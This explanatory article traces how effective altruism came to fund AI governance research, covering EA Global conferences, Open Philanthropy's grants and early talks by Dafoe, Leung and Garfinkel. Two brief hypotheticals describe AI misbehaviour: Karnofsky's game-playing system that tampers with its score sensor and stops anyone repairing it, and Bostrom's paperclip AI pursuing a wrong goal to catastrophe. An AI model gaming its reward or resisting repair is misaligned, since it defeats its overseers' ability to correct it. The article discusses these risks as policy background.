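# Effective altruism and AI governance research: conferences, funding and the question of independence

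## What effective altruism is and how it came to AI policy

Effective altruism is a movement, based on a body of ideas of the same name, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. It began around 2009 among philosophers at Oxford who wanted to give more to charity and to give more carefully. Since about 2015, its donors have also paid for much of the research on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. People dispute whether that research can be independent of its funders, and in 2026 the dispute also became political as Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name.

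### From a pledge to a movement

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, decided in 2009 to give a large share of his income to effective charities. Friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar, and in November of that year Ord, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income for life to the organisations they believe are most cost-effective. Giving What We Can's *Our history* reports 64 members and $21 million in pledges after one year. Membership has since passed 12,000.

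In February 2011 the same circle quietly opened 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) describes this as a shift from focusing only on charity to considering how to live one's whole life. The growing community needed a name, and seventeen people chose one on 3 December 2011 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which now supports the movement, runs its conferences and moderates its online forum.

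*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes effective altruism as both the use of evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and the use of those findings to try to improve the world. "The good" tentatively means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition includes no duty to give. MacAskill reports that 80 per cent of the movement's leaders surveyed in 2015 wanted no element of sacrifice in it, and leaving out moral commands lets people with very different ethical views take part. The definition also doesn't name a cause, and effective altruists came to work on malaria nets, cage-free hens and AI by comparing them with other options.

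### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

The comparison usually turns on three criteria. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets them out as a product, which in full looks like this:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

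The equation is true by definition, since its inner terms cancel, but it is useful for splitting one hard question into three easier ones. Importance, or scale, is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that would go away if resources doubled. Neglectedness matters because a given sum is a larger percentage increase where few others are spending.

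A hypothetical example shows how much the last factor can matter. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a problem, and doubling that would solve a tenth of it. An extra $1 million would raise spending by 10 per cent and solve about 1 per cent of the problem. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, and doubling that would still solve a tenth, the same $1 million would solve about 0.01 per cent.

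In 2015 nobody had such numbers for AI. There was no agreed measure of the problem or of the fraction solved, and donors who applied the test relied on judgement.

### Longtermism and the argument about AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a page on the movement's own website, argues that far more people may live in the future than have ever lived so far, so helping them may be among the most important things anyone can do. Extinction risk connects this view to AI. The effects of most good deeds fade or become untraceable over the centuries, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would prevent all later generations from existing. Even a small reduction in the chance of such a catastrophe therefore has, on paper, an enormous expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of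 getting it), and any technology that might cause one becomes a higher priority.

The weak point is the premise that it matters greatly if people who would have been born never are. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism does not imply this, because its formal version compares only worlds that contain the same individuals, and extinction changes which individuals exist. Someone can therefore be an effective altruist in the full sense and reject longtermism, and many people in the movement concentrate on present problems.

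Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), made the detailed argument that AI might be such a technology. Ord also worked at FHI, which directly connected Bostrom's work to effective altruism. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that machines might pass quickly from human-level ability to something far beyond it, that the result could be a very powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests, and that such an agent could cause human extinction. In one of the book's examples, a factory AI with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. The AI could do this even if it understood what people want, because it would still be pursuing the wrong goal.

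### A donor decides, 2015–2016

Open Philanthropy was the donor that acted on this argument. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Coefficient Giving's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes a tiny field. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had run on about £700,000 in 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that does mathematical work on making AI safe, had taken in $1.2 million in 2014. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, and about 300 applicants had asked for a total of nearly $100 million. So the cause was neglected,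 and people were ready to work on it. It was much less clear whether their work would help. The largest risks were probably decades away, and early research might prove redundant if others did the important work later, when they could see the dangers better. The reviewers called Bostrom's argument "highly speculative", though they found the published criticisms of it mostly unconvincing.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy and had once thought AI risk a strange preoccupation of effective altruists, announced that the organization would make it a major priority. The announcement relied on a new term, transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such AI need not think like a person. Under a more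 concrete version of the definition, AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology of that consequence, or if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016. Surveillance or weapons technology that drove a change of that size by itself would also qualify.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10 per cent or more. He described that view as moderately robust, but was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1 per cent. He based the estimate less on data than on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He distrusted expert surveys, in which people mostly answer off the cuff. All three advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and he conceded that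 they were not a representative sample. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the funder's later retrospective, Berger and Oehlsen recall that the estimate felt very bold at the time and judge that such early views now seem accurate or even conservative.

Karnofsky's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (which has the same title as the 2015 review), applied the three criteria. It rated importance as extremely high, even after discounting the stakes for a 10 per cent probability. The main dangers were misuse, for instance by authoritarian governments or terrorists, and accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. Little of this argument depends on longtermism, because a catastrophe before 2036 would kill people who are already alive, and Karnofsky based his case on that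 period rather than on the number of people yet to be born. On neglectedness, Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk's attention had moved to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

Karnofsky called tractability his "biggest reservation". Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work on such a distant technology could easily come to nothing. He overcame this reservation because some technical problems already looked workable, and because steady funding for people and institutions, which funders call field-building, could create a field that would be useful later even if its first results were not.

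Policy research received the weakest endorsement in the exercise. Karnofsky thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and worried that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund institutions that could say when regulation made sense, even if their answer for the foreseeable future was "not yet". Doubts about regulation remained in 2020. Berger and Oehlsen quote Luke Muehlhauser, who came to direct the funder's AI governance programme, asking that year whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards.

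In Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, Muehlhauser justified going ahead as "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts that much of its money will miss, so long as a few grants succeed on a very large scale. The reasoning is coherent, but it means the test rules out little. An enormous benefit multiplied by a small chance of success is still large, so the other two criteria will not reveal that a donor has overestimated the stakes. Karnofsky saw a related danger in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and fellow effective altruists. Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25. Most of those researchers were broadly supportive, but few had thought much about the subject, and some prominent people whom the staff expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

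### What AI governance research studies

Open Philanthropy's AI programme had a technical side and a policy side from the start. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), then the officer in charge of the programme, distinguished misalignment risks (whether AI systems will reliably do what people want) from strategic risks (how influential actors will react to advanced AI).

One of Karnofsky's examples shows how technical and governance researchers divide the work. A much more capable version of a program that learns to play a game by maximising its score might find that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the score and stop anyone from repairing the sensor. Technical safety researchers look for a design in which tampering earns no reward. Governance researchers assume that some developers will lack such a design or skip it, and ask who should test systems before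 release, how an inspector could verify compliance, and what happens if one company or country holds back while its rivals continue. When the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for AI policy centres in 2015, it asked governance questions such as whether rules should apply to organisations, nations or the whole world, and whether monitoring should cover software, hardware or individual projects.

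Two institutions did much of the early work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy to advise policymakers in Washington on AI and other technologies. Its first director was a former head of an American intelligence research agency.

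Research on present harms, often called AI ethics, has its origins outside effective altruism. It studies discrimination by systems already in use, the accountability of the firms that deploy them, and whose interests they serve. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate this work is from safety research. They gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted the authors by the vocabulary of their papers, and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The conferences cover machine learning and language processing, so the figure is only indirect evidence about policy institutes. The camps are also less separate than that figure suggests, because by the same sorting half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both sides.

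The separation reflects a disagreement about priorities. Critics of safety research argue that speculative catastrophes draw money, talent and attention away from people whom AI harms now. The opposing complaint is that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. Karnofsky had already applied the three criteria in 2016 and ranked job losses and inequality below misuse and accidents, because he thought they would probably develop gradually and do less extreme damage, and were somewhat less neglected. Berger and Oehlsen say that the funder is typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. Someone who studies biased hiring software could fairly read that as a disagreement about policy as well as a different choice of topic.

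### Who counts as an effective altruist

Nobody can say how many effective altruists work in AI governance, because the movement has no membership and no central authority. Surveys reach only those who choose to answer. *Frequent questions & honest objections* describes some people as part of the movement and others as inspired by its ideas without identifying with it. The essay *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* treats the question of who "counts" as moot, since anyone who honestly tries to work out how to do the most good is already taking part. That is a generous invitation, but it is useless for measuring influence because it would include many people who have never heard of the movement.

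Accounts differ on how closely Dario Amodei is tied to effective altruism. Karnofsky met him partly through the movement. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls Amodei a key figure in its early days who now distances himself from it, and adds that his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who now works at the company. But according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), neither sibling has ever identified as an effective altruist. People have had reason to avoid the label since 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous supporter, was later convicted of fraud. Opponents of AI regulation, however, benefit from applying the label widely.

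Funding is not a reliable guide to belief either. Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy funded many grantees who disagreed about both the nature of the risks and the best response to them. That is the funder's own account, but a policy analyst can be paid with money from Moskovitz and Tuna and have no interest in effective altruism. Many committed effective altruists also have nothing to do with AI. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP in a report carried by eNCA that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, and that global health has received much more money for years. Open Philanthropy's totals in 2019 were consistent with this, at more than $327 million for global health and development and about $110 million for AI.

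Specific ties to effective altruism, such as a grant, a job, a conference talk or a person's own use of the term, are easier to establish than whether someone is an effective altruist. People often have one of these ties without the others, and a grant from Open Philanthropy is not evidence that the recipient is a longtermist.

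## How EA Global conferences work

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global (EAG), the movement's main conference series, mainly to move people into work it considers important. In CEA's *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) and the discussion below it, staff describe the main benefit as new contacts and conversations that lead people into more useful careers or get them there sooner. Someone who wants to work on AI policy can apply, meet a dozen people in the field over a weekend, and hear about a job or a grant from one of them.

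The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had held 24 EA Global conferences by August 2025, according to its *10 years of EA Global* (2025). Local organisers run a cheaper related series, EAGx, with CEA's support. By April 2026 there had been 67 EAGx conferences and 18 smaller summits, with more than 24,500 attendees in 20 countries, according to *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026).

### The 2015 conference at Google

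The first three EA Global conferences took place in California, Oxford and Melbourne within a month in 2015. About 400 people attended the California conference, which ran from 31 July to 2 August on a Google campus in Mountain View. The main panel, on AI risk, included Bostrom, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Dylan Matthews, a journalist who knew the movement mainly for its work on poverty and farm animals, found that most people at the conference wanted to talk about AI. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he reported that several attendees had called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. He described the movement as "very white, very male" and dominated by tech workers. He thought computer science graduates had convinced each other that the best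 way to save the world was computer science research.

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that people focused on AI were a minority. They pointed out that, just before the AI panel, the audience had heard from a Google executive who directed $100 million a year towards education, development and renewable energy. They called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty, and accepted that the movement could be more diverse and less pleased with itself.

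Matthews has since retracted his main criticism. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), he writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss the technology. Of the people he met at the conference, Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which works on technical AI safety. Olah already worked on AI at Google in 2015, though, so these careers are weak evidence of the conference's influence. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving. His retraction doesn't cover his remarks about who belonged to the movement. He also writes that because of him, later conferences were no longer on the record for journalists.

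### From application to job

Admission is selective. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) intends EA Global for people who are ready to act on the movement's ideas, while EAGx also takes people at an earlier stage. For 2023, according to CEA's *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*, it tried letting a few advisers who worked on building the movement admit people themselves. In late 2024, CEA staff said in *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team activities* that they had adjusted the admissions bar to welcome people with skills the movement lacked, even if they were not yet deeply involved. Li, McCurdy and colleagues nevertheless say in *CEA is growing again* (2026) that attendance grew in 2025 without any change in the bar. Perhaps they mean that the standard was different but no lower.

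Admitted applicants can attend talks and workshops, but organisers expect most of the benefit to come from other parts of the conference. CEA removed a stage from its 2024 Boston conference, saving about $55,000, and only a couple of people complained in the feedback survey that there was too little to watch. Recordings of earlier talks had drawn few viewers.

The one-to-one meetings matter more. Attendees book these meetings, often for half an hour, from a list of participants in an app. Students ask researchers for advice, and people with projects look for collaborators or funders. Robert Harling, who runs the series, estimates in *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* (2025) that more than 10,000 meetings probably took place that weekend. With 1,596 attendees and two people per meeting, that would be about a dozen each.

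The conferences also include an organisation fair, and some groups recruit attendees on the spot. At the 2024 London conference, Giving What We Can persuaded 12 people to take its pledge and another 23 to try a temporary one.

Several of the outcomes CEA reports from 2024 concern AI policy. At the Bay Area conference, a law professor and a state legislator met and began working on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. The same professor met someone from an AI policy think tank in Washington and later joined its board. Another attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied and became a fellow. In London, someone preparing a think tank's response to a consultation on the EU's AI Act got comments from staff at AI companies, at other think tanks, and at METR and Apollo, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The conference can therefore affect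 policy work without anyone changing jobs, and in this case it also gave employees of companies that the Act regulates an early look at a think tank's plans.

CEA chooses cities with such meetings in mind. Its staff say that the best-connected people are much less likely to travel to places where few others in the movement live. CEA held a conference in Washington in 2022 and chose New York in 2025 partly because it was close to policy professionals, philanthropists and the media.

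### Attendance, cost and who pays

EA Global grew quickly until 2022, when three conferences drew about 1,300 to 1,500 people each. FTX collapsed late that year, and CEA cut meals and most travel grants for 2023. The table shows CEA's published figures, though CEA has not always counted them the same way.

| Year | Attendance | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 400 at the Google campus | No figure |
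| 2017 | About 1,200 across three conferences | No figure |
| 2022 | About 1,300–1,500 at each of three conferences | Up to $3.6 million for one conference |
| 2023 | About 1,500 in London | About $2,000 per attendee, or $1,900 after attendees' payments |
| 2024 | 2,870 across three conferences (2,294 different people) | About $1,600 per attendee, or $1,300 after attendees' payments |
| 2025 | 2,943 different people; 1,596 in London | About $850 per attendee in London after attendees' payments |

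Total attendance fell by roughly a third between 2022 and 2024. The number of individual attendees then rose by 28 per cent in 2025, and the London conference that June was the largest EA Global yet. Total attendance in 2025 was probably still below its 2022 peak. If each person went to as many conferences as in 2024, the total would have been about 3,700, compared with at least 3,900 in 2022. Robinson, the head of CEA, told AFP that "we're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at the New York conference in mid-October 2026.

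Most of the money goes on venues and food. Few buildings in a given city can hold 1,500 people, and most of these require organisers to use the in-house caterer. CEA expected to pay $550,000 for three meals and some snacks at the 2023 Boston conference. It brought the cost of every 2024 conference below $1.5 million by finding cheaper venues and serving fewer meals. Conference costs exclude salaries, software and office space, which would have added about a quarter in 2022 and 2023.

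Attendees paid only 4.7 per cent of the conferences' costs in 2023 and 16 per cent, or about $675,000, in 2024, and donors paid the rest. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $23,153,562 for CEA, and two smaller ones, of $990,000 and $460,000, to help it separate from its parent charity, Effective Ventures. The largest grant, which supports all of CEA's work, including its forum and local groups, is more than five times what the 2024 conferences cost.

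CEA defends the subsidy by arguing that experienced people might not come at full price, since they often give more help at a conference than they receive, and that many of those who gain most are students or people without steady work. Both points are reasonable, but the subsidy also means that one donor can pay for both the conference where a young researcher meets a think tank's director and the job that follows.

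### How much the conferences change careers

CEA's staff would ideally judge EA Global by the career changes it produces per dollar, weighted by importance, but they said in 2023 that they had no such measure. They mostly tracked attendance, satisfaction and the number of "connections" people made. A connection is someone an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. For 2024, CEA reported more than 27,000 connections, and attendees rated the event as about six times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time.

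Such totals are rough estimates. CEA has calculated them by multiplying the average number of connections that survey respondents report by the number of attendees. *The best EA Global yet?* acknowledges that this probably overstates the total, because people who were more engaged in the event are also more likely to answer the survey. About 80 per cent of respondents in 2021 said they had made an important professional connection, such as a possible employer or funder, but these connections may not lead to jobs or funding. CEA asks about concrete results three or four months later, and only 5 to 10 per cent of attendees reply. The stories about the law professor and the AI safety fellow come from those replies.

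Open Philanthropy collected more detailed evidence through a survey between September and November 2020, to guide its grants. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it invited people whom its staff and advisers knew and expected to do unusually valuable work, most of them involved or interested in longtermist causes. It received 217 responses. Respondents first listed anything in their lives that had increased the good they expected to do, and picked the four most important items. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups connected with the movement, from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot", and named the three that had helped them most.

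CEA was among the most important influences on several measures, and most of its score in the ratings came from EA Global and EAGx. But when respondents could name any influence, fewer than 8 per cent put CEA among their top four. That still placed it third among the organisations, writings and groups on the list, because the answers ranged from medical school to "my mom". The published results give no separate percentage for EA Global. They may also understate its influence, since respondents gave about 30 per cent of the credit to specific people, some of whom they could have met at a conference.

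The survey may also overstate the influence of Open Philanthropy and the projects it funds. The answers were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, and respondents ranked it first or second when the form listed it as an option, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unprompted. Some may have been crediting it for grants to other organisations on the list, and others may have been polite to a possible source of money. Rose advises readers to mostly ignore that ranking, and describes the survey as primarily data about success stories. It could not reach people who had attended a conference, disliked it and left. Most of the effects also dated from 2015 to 2018, when EA Global was much smaller.

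Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger survey from the same year that was open to anyone in the movement, had different results. Respondents most often credited personal contacts (38.7 per cent), the 80,000 Hours website (37.1 per cent) and GiveWell (32.1 per cent) with helping them have a positive impact. EA Global was not among the six most common answers.

None of these surveys has a comparison group. CEA admits people who already seem likely to do valuable work, so many of them would have found such work anyway. Its newer method has the same problem. It uses public LinkedIn profiles to count people who took part in CEA's programmes during the previous three years and now hold jobs CEA considers high-impact. That number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025, but Li and colleagues say they do not claim that CEA caused all these career changes. Comparing applicants who were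 narrowly admitted with those narrowly rejected would be a better test. The evidence so far supports the claim that some people find jobs and collaborators at EA Global, but it does not show how many would have found them elsewhere.

### A narrow pool

Respondents to the movement's 2024 survey were 68.8 per cent male and 75 per cent white, with an average age of 32.4, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). About 70 per cent leaned left politically, and the group was highly educated. Respondents chose to take the survey, so they may differ from the people who attend EA Global or work on AI policy.

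The route into longtermist work is also narrow in other ways. Open Philanthropy's respondents first heard of the movement's ideas at the age of 20, on average. Of the credit they gave to local groups, between 40 and 55 per cent went to student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. The format of EA Global favours the same kind of person, because a weekend conference suits students and people who cannot take time off work. In 2023 a father of two wrote that he had skipped that year's London conference partly because it took up a weekend. A CEA organiser replied that weekends probably suited most attendees better, as few of them have children.

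For a policy field, the most obvious problem is a lack of experience. A group of young graduates from a few universities will include few people who have run a regulator or negotiated for a trade union, and such people might ask different questions about AI. Hiring through personal contacts can make this worse. The political imbalance is also a practical handicap, since AI policy in Washington needs support from Republicans.

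In 2015 Matthews treated the small size of the group worried about AI as a reason for doubt. He now thinks that larger and more respectable institutions were worse at predicting the technology. This only partly answers the doubt, because people can be right about how fast AI will improve and still know little about which rules an agency could enforce or who would bear their cost.

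## What speakers at EA Global argued about AI policy

Allan Dafoe, Jade Leung, Ben Garfinkel, Jeffrey Ding and Cullen O'Keefe gave the best-documented early talks on AI governance at EA Global, between 2017 and 2019. All five belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or its offshoot GovAI, but their views differed. Garfinkel and Ding used their talks to criticise work by FHI's own researchers.

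### Dafoe's call for research on grand strategy

Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, spoke in Boston in 2017 and began with war, his academic subject. He thought a research group that wanted to reduce the harm from war would be mistaken to start with the most common kind, civil wars that kill a few thousand people. The two world wars caused most of the deaths, and extending the observed distribution of war sizes upwards suggests that most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. No such war has happened, but there is a small chance of one. He then added the loss of everyone who would have lived afterwards. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make 10,000 trillion lives, if each lasts a century. Lowering the chance of extinction by one ten-trillionth would then save a thousand lives on average. Dafoe told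 the audience not to take the numbers too seriously.

He argued that AI was a risk of this kind. In a survey he and his colleagues had run, AI researchers gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that machines would outperform all humans at every task within 10 or 20 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent.

Dafoe's case for studying the politics of AI depended on a conjecture about testing. Making an advanced AI system do what its developer wants may not be very hard if there is time to test the finished system, as companies test a drug before selling it, but it may be nearly impossible without that time. If so, safety depends on whether developers can wait for testing, and a company or country that fears losing a race may feel that it cannot. Dafoe therefore wanted urgent research on "grand strategy", including how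 such races work, how AI might upset the military balance, what countries without a company like Google would do, and what voting rule should govern an organisation that controls a superintelligence. He said the field was where technical AI safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people worked on it full time.

In his career advice, he said the field needed virtually every skill, from mathematical modelling of AI races to media work and administration, and he invited people to write to him. He admitted that political science, his own discipline, was an awkward fit for the subject because political scientists like data and there is little data about the future.

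Someone in the audience asked why anyone should build such systems at all, given a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Dafoe replied that AI might help cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping progress was "politically infeasible". He gave no argument for the second claim, which matters because researchers who assume progress can't be stopped will study how to make a race safer and spend little time on how countries might agree to end one.

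The research did follow, and the Future of Humanity Institute was soon promoting Dafoe's paper *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. Dafoe went on to found GovAI before moving to Google DeepMind. His warning about rivalry has held up better than his hopes for cooperation. In 2017 he thought that the Partnership on AI, a private-sector body that had recently admitted some non-profits, might guide the technology well in the near term, and that different communities might agree on principles and then build institutions around them. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Washington had reportedly insisted beforehand that the text leave out existential risk.

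### Leung's case for company leadership

Dafoe did not prescribe who should govern AI. In a talk the following year, Leung, GovAI's head of research and partnerships, proposed that companies should lead. The published transcript, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), treats regulation as only one part of governance, which also requires setting common measurements, obtaining commitments and checking that people keep them.

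The first of her three propositions was that states are badly equipped to lead while AI governance is taking shape. She said their authority ends at their borders and their laws are written as if technology did not change. Few officials know enough to judge where AI is going, so governments either clamp down early out of fear or do too little too late.

The second argument was that private AI labs can do better because they have the experts, see new results as they happen, and already operate across many countries.

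The third proposition, that companies have reason to lead in the public interest, needed the most defence. Leung's argument assumed only that companies care about profit. She said that bad regulation is expensive, citing American biotechnology firms that had lost money to product bans and export controls. A firm that wants to avoid such rules should therefore do in advance what a sensible regulator would have demanded. Customers and employees can also punish a company, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently found. She added that a firm that plans for the long term needs functioning markets and a stable society.

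She also cited two precedents. Companies that synthesise DNA began screening orders for malicious customers voluntarily, and a few years later the practice became US policy. IBM and another firm developed much of the early commercial encryption that became a US standard.

Leung did not think companies were sufficient, because they cannot pass laws and outsiders are better at monitoring compliance. When an audience member pointed out that AI labs are not democratic institutions, Leung answered that one might accept this in exchange for speed and better design. She also hoped that a few important founders would think in "quite aligned ways", but said she did not know what anyone could do if they didn't.

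Leung's talk drew good objections on the movement's forum. One commenter called her picture of regulation a straw man. Governments can set broad principles and leave the details to experts, require companies to show that they have taken suitable precautions, or make named executives legally responsible. Such rules don't need rewriting each time the technology changes, so much of her complaint about speed doesn't apply to them. Two or three years after the talk, a GovAI researcher called Markus wrote in the same discussion that he had moved away from her first two propositions because the European Commission had proposed comprehensive legislation and people better understood which policies made sense. On the third, he agreed that companies had some incentive to behave well but wasn't sure that it outweighed their other incentives.

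In the Future of Life Institute's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (July 2019), Leung worried that people in the field dealt with private labs partly because the labs were familiar and less messy than governments, and that this was a risky bet so early on. By then, GovAI was studying how the US government could control AI research, for example by seizing patents, restricting publications or imposing export controls.

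Several AI developers acted first, as she had said companies could, by adopting safety policies under which certain test results trigger stricter precautions. California then followed the pattern of her DNA example with a law, signed in September 2025, that requires the largest developers to publish such policies.

Europe fits Leung's argument less well. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission proposed the underlying law in 2021, and five years is a long time in AI, so Leung was right about speed. But she was less right about scale, because a regulator with a market as large as Europe's can impose conditions on any company that wants to sell there, wherever its headquarters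 are.

The American case is the most awkward for her argument, because the government acted quickly and without a new statute. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials early access to leading models, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

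In her argument about speed, Leung assumed that states govern mainly through laws and regulations, which quickly become outdated. Officials who can order a product off the market don't need to wait for new ones. She had also treated export controls as a cost that companies could avoid by engaging early. Anthropic had engaged early, publishing the first of the new safety policies in 2023, but officials imposed the controls on it anyway. This is a single case, and the order may have had motives unrelated to safety. The nineteen-day ban could even be seen as the fearful clampdown she predicted. But it shows that a company cannot count on good conduct to prevent state intervention.

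On balance, companies wrote many of the early rules, and governments then claimed the power to decide what companies may release. That power is roughly the recourse that Leung could not find in 2018. Governments also addressed their lack of expertise by hiring experts. By June 2025, The AI Summit London's *Global AI Policy* (2025) listed Leung herself as chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

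Her preference for private governance still has defenders, some well outside effective altruism. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that most proposals for governing AI were premature and that private mechanisms were better than heavy regulation. Ball holds this view even though he takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon.

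### Garfinkel's doubts about the case for AI

Dafoe and Leung assumed that AI was the right thing to work on. Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, asked the community at the 2018 London conference to examine the arguments for that view before committing more resources to the field. Only about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants then went to AI risk, but career advisers in the movement were recommending the field and many people were considering a move into it.

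Garfinkel disputed the usual argument for working on AI, which was that the future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI will probably change it more than any other technology. He accepted these premises but denied that they showed people should work on AI, because a technology can be enormously important without giving anyone much influence over how it turns out. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well could have done little that would have a foreseeable good effect today. Garfinkel argued that to justify the work, one has to find an outcome that is not yet settled and that, once settled, will last for a very long time.

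Garfinkel examined three ways AI might permanently change the course of history. The first was that it might destabilise relations between great powers and lead to war. He found this plausible, but said that researchers had barely studied it and that a war can be terrible without permanently changing history. The second was that decisions about AI might lock in some political or technical arrangement for centuries. He could find few past examples apart from the major religions, and said people had rarely been able to foresee which arrangements would be worth keeping.

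The third candidate was an accident with a very capable system, as in Bostrom's paperclip story. Garfinkel noted that almost all the published argument came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In these stories, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else and only then receives a simple goal, which it pursues with disastrous results. In 2018, machine learning developers tended to choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system gradually became better at meeting it. Researchers had also trained systems to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, so it was unclear why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

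Large language models can follow quite subtle instructions, which supports Garfinkel's point about preferences, although following an instruction in most cases is not the same as following it reliably. His point about the order of events is weaker now, because developers first train a model on huge quantities of text, which gives it broad abilities, and users set it particular tasks afterwards. That is closer to the sequence in Bostrom's story than anything Garfinkel could point to in 2018, though no single system has made the sudden leap in that story.

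He nevertheless concluded that work on AI safety and governance was better than most alternatives, even if the arguments for it were weak. He reasoned that no one could be very confident in any way of improving the distant future, and that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety and governance with very long-term effects in mind. He was much more cautious about policy. Asked what governments should do now, he suggested more expertise and better contact with companies, but hesitated to recommend anything more concrete.

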